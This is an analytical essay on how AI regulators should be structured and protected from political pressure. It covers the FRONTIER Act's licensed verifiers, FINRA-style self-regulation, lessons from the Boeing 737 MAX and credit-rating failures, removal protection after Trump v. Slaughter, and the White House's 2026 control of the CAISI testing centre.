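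EU law makes a separate agency harder to set up than in most countries. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), the Court of Justice held that a European institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers to another body, but not wide discretion over policy. The court relaxed this rule somewhat in 2014, when it let the European Securities and Markets Authority keep a power to ban short selling in emergencies, because the regulation set precise conditions for using it. The authority also registers and fines credit-rating agencies, which shows that a separate EU agency can hold enforcement powers. An AI agency could probably demand documents, test models and fine developers for missing deadlines. Deciding that a systemic risk is serious enough to take a model off the market involves much more discretion, and the Commission might have to keep that decision.

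A separate authority under a single head does not answer to a minister who is also responsible for promoting an industry. It can act quickly and it is clear who is responsible for its decisions, but a president who wants a lenient regulator has to appoint only one person.

The proposed US Department of Artificial Intelligence has this form, although its secretary would sit in the president's cabinet, limiting its independence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the two bills in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would forbid developers from training covered systems, or deploying unreleased ones, until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. It would cover systems from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Understaffing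 an ordinary regulator reduces the burden on industry, but understaffing this department would prolong the pause. Developers would therefore have an unusual reason to want a well-staffed regulator, but also a strong reason to press for an early declaration that the department was ready.

In Britain the debate is more about how many regulators there should be. The government has relied on existing regulators, such as those for data protection and financial services, to deal with AI in their own fields. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A single regulator could take responsibility for frontier models themselves, which no British body does now. But it would know less about banks or hospitals than the existing regulators do, so there is a stronger case for having it oversee the companies that build models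 than the many organisations that use them.

### Commissions and attorneys general

A multi-member commission offers some protection against a single bad appointment. The SEC has five members with staggered terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Members who disagree can publish a dissent, so outsiders can see that a case was closer than it appears from the result. Changing the majority normally takes years, unless the president can dismiss members at will.

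But commissions are slow, and empty seats can stop them from acting. The Federal Election Commission lost its quorum in August 2019 and could not vote on enforcement cases until December 2020, except for about a month that year. An AI commission would need a rule that lets the chair act alone in an emergency and requires the other members to confirm or cancel the decision within days.

An attorney general's unit such as ASSET requires no new institution and already has investigators and lawyers who go to court regularly. However, it mostly acts after something has gone wrong. It can't license assessors or write detailed safety rules, and it seldom employs engineers who could understand a safety framework when it arrives. It works best alongside a technical body. New York has both, though the link between DIGIT and the attorney general is weak.

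For a country starting from scratch, a separate authority with a small board looks like the best choice. The board would decide on sanctions by majority vote, and a chief executive would run inspections and handle urgent matters. A state that can't recruit dozens of specialists would probably do better with a unit inside an existing safety or financial regulator, with the attorney general handling litigation.

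### The office in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, combines several forms. A unit in the Commerce Department would write the rules, private assessors would do most of the checking, and federal and state attorneys general would sue.

Nearly everything in the July text depends on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, license the assessors, review incident reports and rule on disputed redactions. Three sets of regulations would be due within 180 days of enactment. Yet the bill creates the post in one line of its definitions section, which lets the Commerce Secretary appoint anyone. The Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries but would not confirm this one. The bill does not establish an office, authorise a budget or grant special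 hiring powers, and the only fees the under secretary could charge would cover the cost of a register of developers.

The June discussion draft of the bill would have written the testing centre, then called CAISI, into law under a director appointed by the Secretary, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. It would also have authorised $100 million a year for three years. The July bill doesn't mention the centre, so the under secretary would have to assemble a staff and finish three sets of rules in six months, when experienced federal agencies often take longer than that to finish one.

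Delay would weaken the whole scheme. A developer's duty to hire an assessor begins one year after the under secretary first licenses an assessor with capacity for the work. If the office is too weak to issue licences, the duty never begins, and developers can lawfully go without independent verification.

Supporters thought such gaps could be repaired. In a statement that Capitol Releases published, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but noted flaws he wanted fixed.

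Trahan has since tried to fix some of these problems. On 19 November 2026 she released a summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revised bill would create an Office of AI Security, require Senate confirmation of its head, and have the government assign evaluators to developers. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that it would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

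A named office is harder for a Secretary to neglect than a title in a list of definitions, and a confirmation hearing at least forces a nominee to answer questions in public. The aviation and credit-rating cases below show why assigning evaluators is the most important change. These changes won't happen soon. Obernolte told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that he hoped for a hearing in November, and any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, which probably improves the prospects of Trahan's version relative to the one she wrote with Obernolte.

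### How the licensed verifiers would work

The July bill calls its private assessors independent verification organisations, which the state licenses to check a developer's safety practices. Only "very large" developers would need one, meaning companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Fewer than ten companies would probably qualify.

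The bill also requires an annual compliance audit, including for smaller developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own safety framework, while a verifier would judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit every year and still fail verification.

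To get a licence, a verifier would have to show independence from the AI industry and submit a plan with its proposed tests and methods. The under secretary would approve the plan if every part was adequate. Once hired by a developer, the verifier would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. Each report would go to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over a draft that officials never see. Nothing would prevent informal conversations beforehand, however. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the proposed fixes were enough.

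If a verifier concluded between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report this. That could have helped a great deal in the case of the late incident report, because an assessor with access to the company's systems might have noticed the disabled monitoring in the first days of March, while managers were still arguing.

The referral clause is weaker. A verifier "may" refer a violation to the attorneys general, but only a violation of the verification section. The 72-hour reporting deadline is in a different section, so a verifier who knew that the company had missed it would have no express power to refer the violation. Verifiers are required to report a danger only when it amounts to an imminent catastrophic risk.

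Developers would also have considerable freedom to ignore an unfavorable report. They could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but the bill does not directly require them to carry out the verifier's recommendations. The under secretary's regulations might. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verification model and lobbies for it, lists this among its priorities for improvement. It wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

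Fathom argues for this approach on the grounds that AI changes faster than legislators can rewrite technical rules. Competing verifiers can improve their methods, and the government can revoke the licence of one whose work fails in practice. The July bill requires revocation if an AI model the verifier approved proves to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. That exception gives verifiers a good reason to record their concerns in writing.

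However, revocation would be almost the only penalty. The bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victim was killed or seriously injured and wilful misconduct is proved by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that was merely careless would therefore owe the victims nothing. Some protection is still reasonable, since no small firm could insure against a billion-dollar disaster.

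Anthropic's draft bill is lighter still. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and review each developer regularly. Registration usually identifies who is in the market but, unlike licensing, doesn't let officials keep anyone out.

### Copying the stockbrokers' regulator

The most ambitious proposal would have an industry body do most of the regulating. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. In 1938, Congress allowed brokers' associations to regulate their members under the SEC's supervision, and this is the legal basis for FINRA. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must now belong to it. FINRA writes rules of conduct, examines more than 3,000 firms, and can fine, suspend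 or expel them. Members' fees provide most of its funding.

The SEC approves FINRA's main rules, inspects its work and can remove its directors. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private body may exercise. A similar private body for AI would face the same limit.

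FINRA's record is mixed. A committee of its board reported in 2009 that examiners had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud years before it collapsed. The SEC had missed it too, so the failure isn't evidence against self-regulation alone.

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA on 14 July 2026. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with the Treasury Secretary's involvement. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) notes that the president's June order on AI security expressly does not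 authorise mandatory licensing. The compulsory stage would therefore presumably need an act of Congress.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy consider the FINRA form reasonable but think its success depends on details nobody has settled. They worry most about companies funding their own evaluators, much as banks paid for their own credit ratings before 2008. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but the authors warn of "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

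They also point out that evaluators now get access to models only when a company agrees, one release at a time, so the body would need a guaranteed right of access. Most of the people able to do the testing work for the developers. There is no settled science of testing yet, and a certificate may be wrong after the next model update. Secret findings raise further problems. Foreign governments may not accept an American industry-funded body as a judge of international standards, and the public may not trust one that never looks at jobs, privacy or inequality. This last concern seems weaker than the others, because a body that had to measure inequality as well as biological risk would need different staff and would probably do both jobs badly.

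Their first recommendation is to separate the structure and funding of three functions: defining "safe" and "tested", providing shared testing equipment, and carrying out evaluations. Only neutral money would pay for the definitions, while the industry could fund the equipment. This would stop companies from paying for the standard by which others judge them, though in practice neutral money means taxes or philanthropy, and donors also have views on what the standard should be.

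The analogy between brokers and AI developers is even weaker than these critics suggest, for two reasons. First, FINRA has thousands of members, so few of them can threaten its budget. A body funded equally by six AI companies would depend on each for a sixth of its budget, and the companies' representatives would know each other personally. Second, FINRA works under the SEC, a public regulator with thousands of staff and its own enforcement division. The United States has no equivalent for AI, and the SEC's expertise is in markets. If Congress copied FINRA without first building a competent supervisor, AI companies would regulate themselves unsupervised.

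### When regulators relied on the companies they regulated

For decades, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let aircraft makers' employees carry out some of its checks. Before 2009, the FAA appointed the Boeing engineers who did this work, and they reported to FAA staff. Under the system that replaced this arrangement, Boeing chose the engineers and they reported to Boeing managers.

In 2012, during the design of the 737 MAX, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when new flight-control software, MCAS, wrongly pushed the nose down. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of this and did not tell the agency. Boeing later made MCAS considerably more powerful without key FAA officials realising it. Two 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and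 March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, MCAS had responded to false readings from a single sensor.

Besides ignorance, investigators found pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of these employees reported undue pressure. The FAA office that supervised them had roughly 45 people to oversee about 1,500 employees.

American air travel became very safe while the FAA was delegating much of this work, so the 737 MAX case doesn't show that delegation always fails. The agency's acting head told senators in 2019 that taking all the work back would require about 10,000 more employees. Delegation failed on the 737 MAX because the people doing the work depended on Boeing for their careers, and the FAA had too few staff supervising them to notice what they left out. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA a say over which company employees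 may act for it and by penalising managers who interfere with them.

Credit ratings show that an outside firm can have the same problem. Investors paid agencies such as Moody's for ratings until about 1970, when the agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. Many banks and pension funds could hold only highly rated bonds, so issuers needed a good rating to sell to them. A bank with a new mortgage security could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous.

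In 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report. The agencies' models also assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once, so payment by issuers wasn't the only cause. But the first agency to correct its model would have lost customers to the others.

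In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities, so that issuers could no longer choose their own. Negotiators replaced the board with a study in the final law, and the SEC never adopted the idea. Trahan's November revision would apply roughly the same approach to AI evaluators.

### Who picks the assessor, and who pays

The best evidence that this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that the researchers ran with the state regulator on nearly 500 plants. Half the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from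 a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was well above it. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. The result is probably more worrying for AI, because judging a model's safeguards is much harder than measuring smoke, and a lenient judgement is harder to expose than a false reading.

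An assessor chosen by the developer can have a financial reason to write mild reports, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a contract is worth $40 million over five years, and a harsh report makes the assessor 40 percentage points more likely to lose it. Honesty then costs the assessor $16 million on average. Suppose also that an assessor loses a licence worth $50 million if it is caught writing a dishonestly mild report. Honesty is then more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 32 per cent. Catastrophes are too rare to expose that many bad reports, so officials would have to find them by repeating assessments. The July FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary order a fresh assessment to validate earlier findings, but an office with no budget would hardly do this for a third of all reports. If the government assigns the assessor for a fixed term, the developer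 can't end the contract, so an honest report no longer puts that income at risk and occasional checks are enough.

Control over assessors' funding matters more than its source. Developers can reasonably pay for assessments through a compulsory levy that they can't reduce after a bad report. The July bill forbids developers from making a compliance auditor's pay depend on the result, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

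Illinois will soon face this problem. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq, and from 2028 each large developer will hire its own auditor. The state could reduce the pressure cheaply by requiring multi-year contracts that only the attorney general can end early.

California's two measures deal with the auditors themselves. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct. That would help identify auditors with a bad record, but a developer could still shop for a lenient one with a clean record. SB 813, in its original 2025 form, let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. A certificate that protects against lawsuits is worth a lot of money, as a triple-A rating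 was. Attaching such a benefit to an assessment would be unwise while the developer still chooses the assessor.

### What the state has to keep

A legislature can fairly safely delegate a task to private assessors when public officials could detect the assessors' mistakes. Running a standard test of whether a model helps users make biological weapons meets this condition, because someone else can repeat the test. So does checking whether security controls work, or comparing a company's practice with its published framework. Private firms may well do these jobs better than a new public office, and they can pay salaries that attract engineers.

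Other tasks require a judgement about how much danger the public should accept, which repeating a test cannot settle. The July FRONTIER Act delegates too much of this judgement to verifiers. They would weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, so a private firm hired by the developer would decide whether a new product justifies some chance of mass deaths. The under secretary could narrow the verifiers' discretion by setting thresholds in regulations, for example by listing capabilities that require specified safeguards whatever the model's benefits.

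The state also has to license and assign the assessors, decide whether a developer broke the law, set the penalty, and order a model's withdrawal. The EU already divides the work this way, since the Commission chooses any outside experts who evaluate a model and then makes the decision itself.

Keeping those decisions is of little use unless the public body has people who understand the evidence. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Government offices are short of capacity too, but they don't need to match the whole private market. If eight developers each received two reports a year, repeating a quarter of them would mean four full assessments, which a team of perhaps twenty specialists could manage.

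Such a team would also let the state take work back when an assessor fails. After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX and had its own inspectors do it. The agency let Boeing resume part of that work only in September 2025. A regulator without its own inspectors would have had to leave the job with Boeing or stop deliveries.

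## Appointment, dismissal and instructions from government

A regulator with good inspectors may still drop a case because the government wants it dropped. Suppose an aide to New York's governor phones the head of DIGIT on 15 March 2027, four days after the office receives the late incident report. The aide mentions that the company is about to announce 2,000 jobs in the state and says this would be a bad month to involve the attorney general. The head of DIGIT can ignore the call, but has little legal protection for doing so.

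### Protecting the person who takes the call

A governor who picks the head alone may not need to give instructions, since someone chosen for loyalty will know what the governor wants. Requiring the legislature's consent or specific qualifications makes such a choice harder. But consent only controls who gets the permanent job, and governments can use temporary appointees in the meantime. In November 2026 President Trump fired the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and chose Kirsten Davies for the post, which needs Senate confirmation. Davies could not serve as acting director before confirmation, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*, so the acting job went to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A statute can restrict such appointments by making a career deputy the automatic stand-in and limiting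 how long anyone may serve without confirmation.

With a fixed term, the head of DIGIT could expect to keep the job after refusing the aide. On a board, staggered terms also slow a takeover by a new government. If five members serve seven-year terms that end at even intervals, a seat falls vacant about every 17 months, and a new government that wants to appoint three members has to wait between 34 and 50 months. The terms should not be renewable, because a member who hopes for a second one has a reason to please whoever grants it. However, members nearing the end of a non-renewable term may start thinking about jobs with developers.

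Terms of office mean little without removal protection, a rule that the government may dismiss an official only for stated reasons such as misconduct. The strength of that protection depends on who judges whether the reason is genuine and whether the official stays in post in the meantime. In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations about her mortgages that she denies. Ten months later the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave in place an order that keeps her in office while the case continues. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, in a passage quoted by Ballotpedia, that lifting the order would turn her protection "into little more than at-will employment". The courts may still find that Trump had good cause. But if an accusation were enough to remove an official until the case ended, a government could use a baseless one almost as effectively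 as a true one.

None of this prevents the phone call. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids data protection authorities to seek or take instructions from anyone, and under a similar rule the head of DIGIT could tell the aide that the request was unlawful. Such a ban is hard to enforce, because a call leaves little evidence and an aide can convey a wish without giving an instruction, for example by asking how the file is going. A ban that also covers general policy probably goes too far. A government can reasonably tell an AI regulator to prioritize biological risk, but not to be lenient with one company.

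Requiring a government to publish its instructions to an enforcement body discourages political pressure by making it embarrassing, without banning it. Germany's competition act requires the economics ministry to publish its general instructions to the Federal Cartel Office. A stricter version for AI would cover individual cases as well. Any official who wanted DIGIT to drop a matter would have to ask in writing. DIGIT would publish the letter within two weeks, with secrets removed, so hardly any aide would sign one. Officials could still hint at what they want, so DIGIT should also log its contacts with the governor's office and show the log to the state's auditors.

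### What EU law asks of national authorities

Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but contains no rules on terms, dismissal or instructions. The best guide to how judges might read this requirement is data protection law, where a 1995 directive required authorities to act with "complete independence".

Two judgments explain what that phrase requires. *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07) concerned the authorities that check how private companies handle personal data. Germany's federal states had placed these authorities under the oversight of the state governments, and the Commission took Germany to court. Germany argued that the authorities only had to be independent of the companies they supervised, and that state oversight merely kept their decisions lawful. The court's adviser recommended dismissing the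 case because the Commission had not shown that the oversight interfered with the authorities' work (*Opinion of Advocate General Mazák*, 2009).

The judges ruled against Germany in March 2010. According to a summary by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS 2010), which supported the Commission in the case, they held that complete independence excludes any direct or indirect outside influence, including from the government, which may be an interested party. A state government might want a company's database for tax collection or policing, or might want to protect a large local employer. The judges didn't require proof that any state had interfered. Officials who know that a ministry can overturn their decisions may adjust them in advance, which the court called "prior compliance". In New York, this would mean that the governor's office could influence decisions without contacting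 officials. The ruling effectively forced Germany to restructure its authorities (SCL, *EU Commission and EDPS v Germany*, 2010).

*Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12) concerned the early removal of a data protection commissioner. Hungary's parliament elected András Jóri to the post in 2008 for six years. A new constitution replaced his office with a different authority from January 2012, and Hungary ended his term almost three years early. The government argued that it was free to reorganise its own institutions. In April 2014 the court agreed, but held that Hungary had to let the commissioner finish his term. Otherwise any government could remove an official by abolishing the office, and officials would adjust their decisions to avoid this. The judgment came more than two years after Jóri lost the post and did not reinstate him. By then Hungary had appointed someone else for nine years. A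 rule against early dismissal therefore works much better if a court can keep the official in post while it decides, as happened with Cook.

#### Does the reasoning cover AI authorities?

The dangers that the judges described also exist in AI. Governments buy AI systems, use them in policing, and compete to attract developers. An official who supervises an AI company under a minister's oversight has the same reason to comply with the minister's wishes in advance as a data protection official in a German state.

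The legal text is weaker, however, because Article 70 doesn't contain the word "complete". The independence of data protection authorities also has a basis in the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, whereas Article 70 belongs to the tradition of product safety law, in which ministry departments often do the checking. The AI Act does apply the stricter standard to high-risk AI in policing, migration and the courts, where member states must use their data protection authorities or a body with equivalent independence. The legislators evidently chose not to require complete independence for most AI products.

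The court's reasoning therefore probably applies only in part to Article 70. A minister who ordered an authority to drop a case against a favoured company would breach the article. The mere possibility of ministerial oversight was enough for the court to rule against Germany, but it probably would not breach Article 70. It is harder to predict how the court would treat a government that abolished an authority to get rid of its head. In 2016 the court ruled against Spain for dismissing two members of its telecoms regulator during a merger of agencies, but telecoms law had explicit rules on dismissal and Article 70 has none.

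Germany and Italy have chosen different kinds of authority. The German government's implementing bill gives most of the work to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms, energy and railways. The agency sits under the economics ministry, but it has long experience of ruling against large companies, and its president has a five-year term. The bill adds an independent chamber inside the agency for policing, migration and the courts, where the standard is stricter. Italy's AI law of 2025 relies on two agencies closer to the government. The Agency for Digital Italy handles the bodies that certify AI products, and the National Cybersecurity Agency checks the products on the market. The prime minister appoints the cybersecurity agency's director and can dismiss them. Italy's choice would clearly fail the test in *Commission v Germany*. It might still satisfy Article 70 if the prime minister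 stays out of individual cases, but outsiders would have trouble checking that.

#### The Commission's own position

The Commission, rather than either authority, will enforce the rules for frontier models. The act's independence duty, in Article 70, binds only the national authorities that member states choose, so it does not cover the body that oversees the most powerful developers. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the act, which Marcelin describes, would also give the Commission's AI Office supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which national authorities would otherwise supervise under Article 70.

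The EU treaties protect commissioners from outside pressure. Commissioners may not take instructions from any government, and no single country can recall its commissioner. That should help when a government intervenes on behalf of a national AI company. The treaties do not protect against pressure from inside the Commission. A commissioner can instruct the AI Office's staff, and the commissioners for trade and industry share in any decision to fine a developer. In the German case, which the Commission brought, the judges distrusted oversight by a government with economic interests in the companies concerned. The same objection applies to the Commission. Its record of competition fines suggests that the arrangement can work, but success depends on the habits of the people in charge.

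### The American rule after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to be able to protect the heads of federal regulators from being fired at will by the president. In 1933 President Roosevelt fired William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, without citing any of the reasons the statute allowed. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled against Roosevelt, holding that Congress could protect FTC members because the commission's work was mostly like that of a legislature or a court. Congress later gave dozens of commissions similar protection.

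In June 2025, a few weeks after ordering the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license reactors faster, President Trump fired one of its five members, Christopher Hanson. Hanson had about four years left in his term, and the law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He said that Trump had given no cause. By early July the commission was down to three members, the minimum it needed to vote. There is no public evidence that the dismissal changed a particular safety decision. But the remaining members now knew that they could be fired too, which can lead regulators to follow a government's wishes before receiving any instruction.

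President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, telling them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The majority held that the FTC's removal protection violates the separation of powers, and it overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who answers to the voters for how officials use it, and that a president cannot fairly answer for officials he cannot dismiss.

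The decision formally concerns only the FTC, but its reasoning applies much more widely, because the majority treated an agency as exercising executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court as examples of executive power. A federal AI enforcement body would do at least one of these, so removal protection for its head would very likely be void. The ruling does not cover state bodies, because it interprets the powers of the president. New York could still give the head of DIGIT a fixed term, subject to the state constitution. The state's elected attorney general already has strong protection, because the governor cannot dismiss her.

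The court left some questions open. On the same day, in Cook's case, it treated the Federal Reserve as special because of its distinct history, an exception no AI body could plausibly claim. It also did not decide whether the president can directly remove officials whom a department head appoints. In older cases the court let Congress restrict the removal of some of these officials, and more recently it described that exception as covering those with limited duties and no power to make policy. The head of a federal testing laboratory might qualify, but an under secretary who writes safety rules almost certainly would not. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, predicted chaos in the lower courts over such questions. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was exceptionally broad and could give Trump direct control over nearly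 all federal employees.

#### What Congress can still write

The Congressional Research Service suggests several tools that the ruling still allows Congress to use: Senate confirmation, quorum requirements, supermajority votes, and procedures that an agency must follow before it acts. These tools don't all help with the same problem, because a rule that stops a president from harassing one company can make it easier to protect another.

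| Tool | If the president wants a case brought for political reasons | If the president wants a sound case dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Senate confirmation | Keeps out some partisan heads | Keeps out some compliant heads, but an empty post can also stall cases |
| Quorum of four out of five | Stops action once the president has fired two members | Helps the president, who can stop the body by firing two members |
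| Four votes needed out of five | A party with three seats needs a vote from outside it | Helps the president, who needs only two loyal members |
| Deadlines and written reasons | Little effect | Somebody has to sign the refusal |
| Publication of instructions | Exposes the request | Exposes the request |
| Enforcement by states as well | Little effect | A state attorney general can still sue |

For a safety regulator, failure to act is at least as great a danger as overreach, so quorums and large majorities are poor substitutes for removal protection. Deadlines, publication and a role for the states look more useful. The FRONTIER Act already lets state attorneys general sue. Trahan's revision adds Senate confirmation, which is an improvement, but the president could still fire the head of the new AI security office at any time.

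Congress could also require the president to explain a dismissal. It had done this for inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, by requiring 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without giving either. A federal judge later found this unlawful but declined to reinstate them. A notice rule for an AI regulator would need a penalty that doesn't depend on reinstatement, such as a bar on naming an acting successor until Congress has the reasons. After *Slaughter*, it is uncertain whether the courts would accept such a rule.

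### CAISSI, April to November 2026

The recent history of CAISI, the federal testing centre, is the fullest record of how a government can direct a technical AI body that lacks these protections. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, and no law sets out its responsibilities.

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the US government's AI-testing unit. Four days later the White House made him resign. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* relays the Washington Post's account that the White House acted after it realised Burns had worked for the company. His performance can't have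 been the reason, since he had barely started. A rule against hiring from developers would at least have been public and applied to everyone. Chris Fall, a scientist who had held energy posts in Trump's first term, replaced Burns.

The White House also began to control what the centre told the public. In May its officials had the centre take down an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company. In June Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented a new executive order. This instruction became public only because people who knew about it talked to a reporter. The halt was supposed to be temporary. Members of Congress began asking about it in August, but the centre was still not publishing its research in November.

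The centre had little influence on the largest decision of the summer, the export controls on Anthropic's models. It appears to have tested one of them days before the government acted, and Fall received a briefing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the tests seem to have mattered less than a struggle between the president's advisers. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, without including the centre, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Fall resigned that month, and neither he nor the administration gave a public reason. He was the third head to leave in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

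The lines of command then became harder to follow. On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays the story, adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. On 8 November two former officials said that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story. Trump fired Cairncross later that month. Clayton, his acting replacement, oversees 18 intelligence agencies and chairs the president's task force on AI, according to Yeni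 Şafak's *Trump names Jay Clayton acting national cyber director*. Some of CAISSI's staff may therefore now answer informally to the head of American intelligence, though no statute or published order requires them to.

Much of the record comes from unnamed officials, some of whom had lost an argument inside the government. Transformer's sources said the centre went on testing models throughout, and none of these reports shows that anyone altered a result, though critics told the Associated Press they feared this could happen. The record does establish that White House officials could replace the head, stop publication and redirect the staff without changing a law or announcing a reason.

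#### The case for closeness

Supporters of the new arrangement think the centre was too far from power. A White House official told The Information that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to AI decisions because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money, which it badly needs.

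Britain offers some support for this view. Transformer judges the UK AI Security Institute more influential than CAISSI, although neither has regulatory powers. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. In the documents they publish with new models, OpenAI and Anthropic both list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISSI found. The institute also has far more staff and money than CAISSI, so its closeness to the prime minister can't fully explain its greater influence.

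Closeness to the president makes more sense for an evaluator than for an enforcement body. An evaluator's findings matter only if somebody powerful reads them, so access to the president is valuable. An enforcement body gains much less from access because its decisions bind developers regardless of the president's interest. It also has more to lose, because a president who can shape its decisions can fine a company or spare it, whereas shaping a test result can embarrass the company. Even for an evaluator, the law could combine access with a duty to publish. Transformer describes a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write the centre's role into law. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but to prevent another June, the bill would also need to require publication of the assessments, with sensitive details removed, and to say who may delay one and for how long.

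### The democratic objection to independence

Every protection in this section makes it harder for an elected government to control unelected officials. The majority in *Slaughter* objected to this, quoting James Madison's idea of a "chain of dependence", in which officials depend on the president and the president depends on the people. It also argued that an agency free from the president often ends up serving members of Congress, who seek favours of their own. In SCL's *The Independence Illusion*, a British commentator raised a similar doubt about the German ruling. He pointed out that even judges answer to somebody if they sleep through a hearing. The German oversight that the court condemned checked whether the authorities were acting rationally, lawfully and proportionately, and he thought a democracy surely needed such a check.

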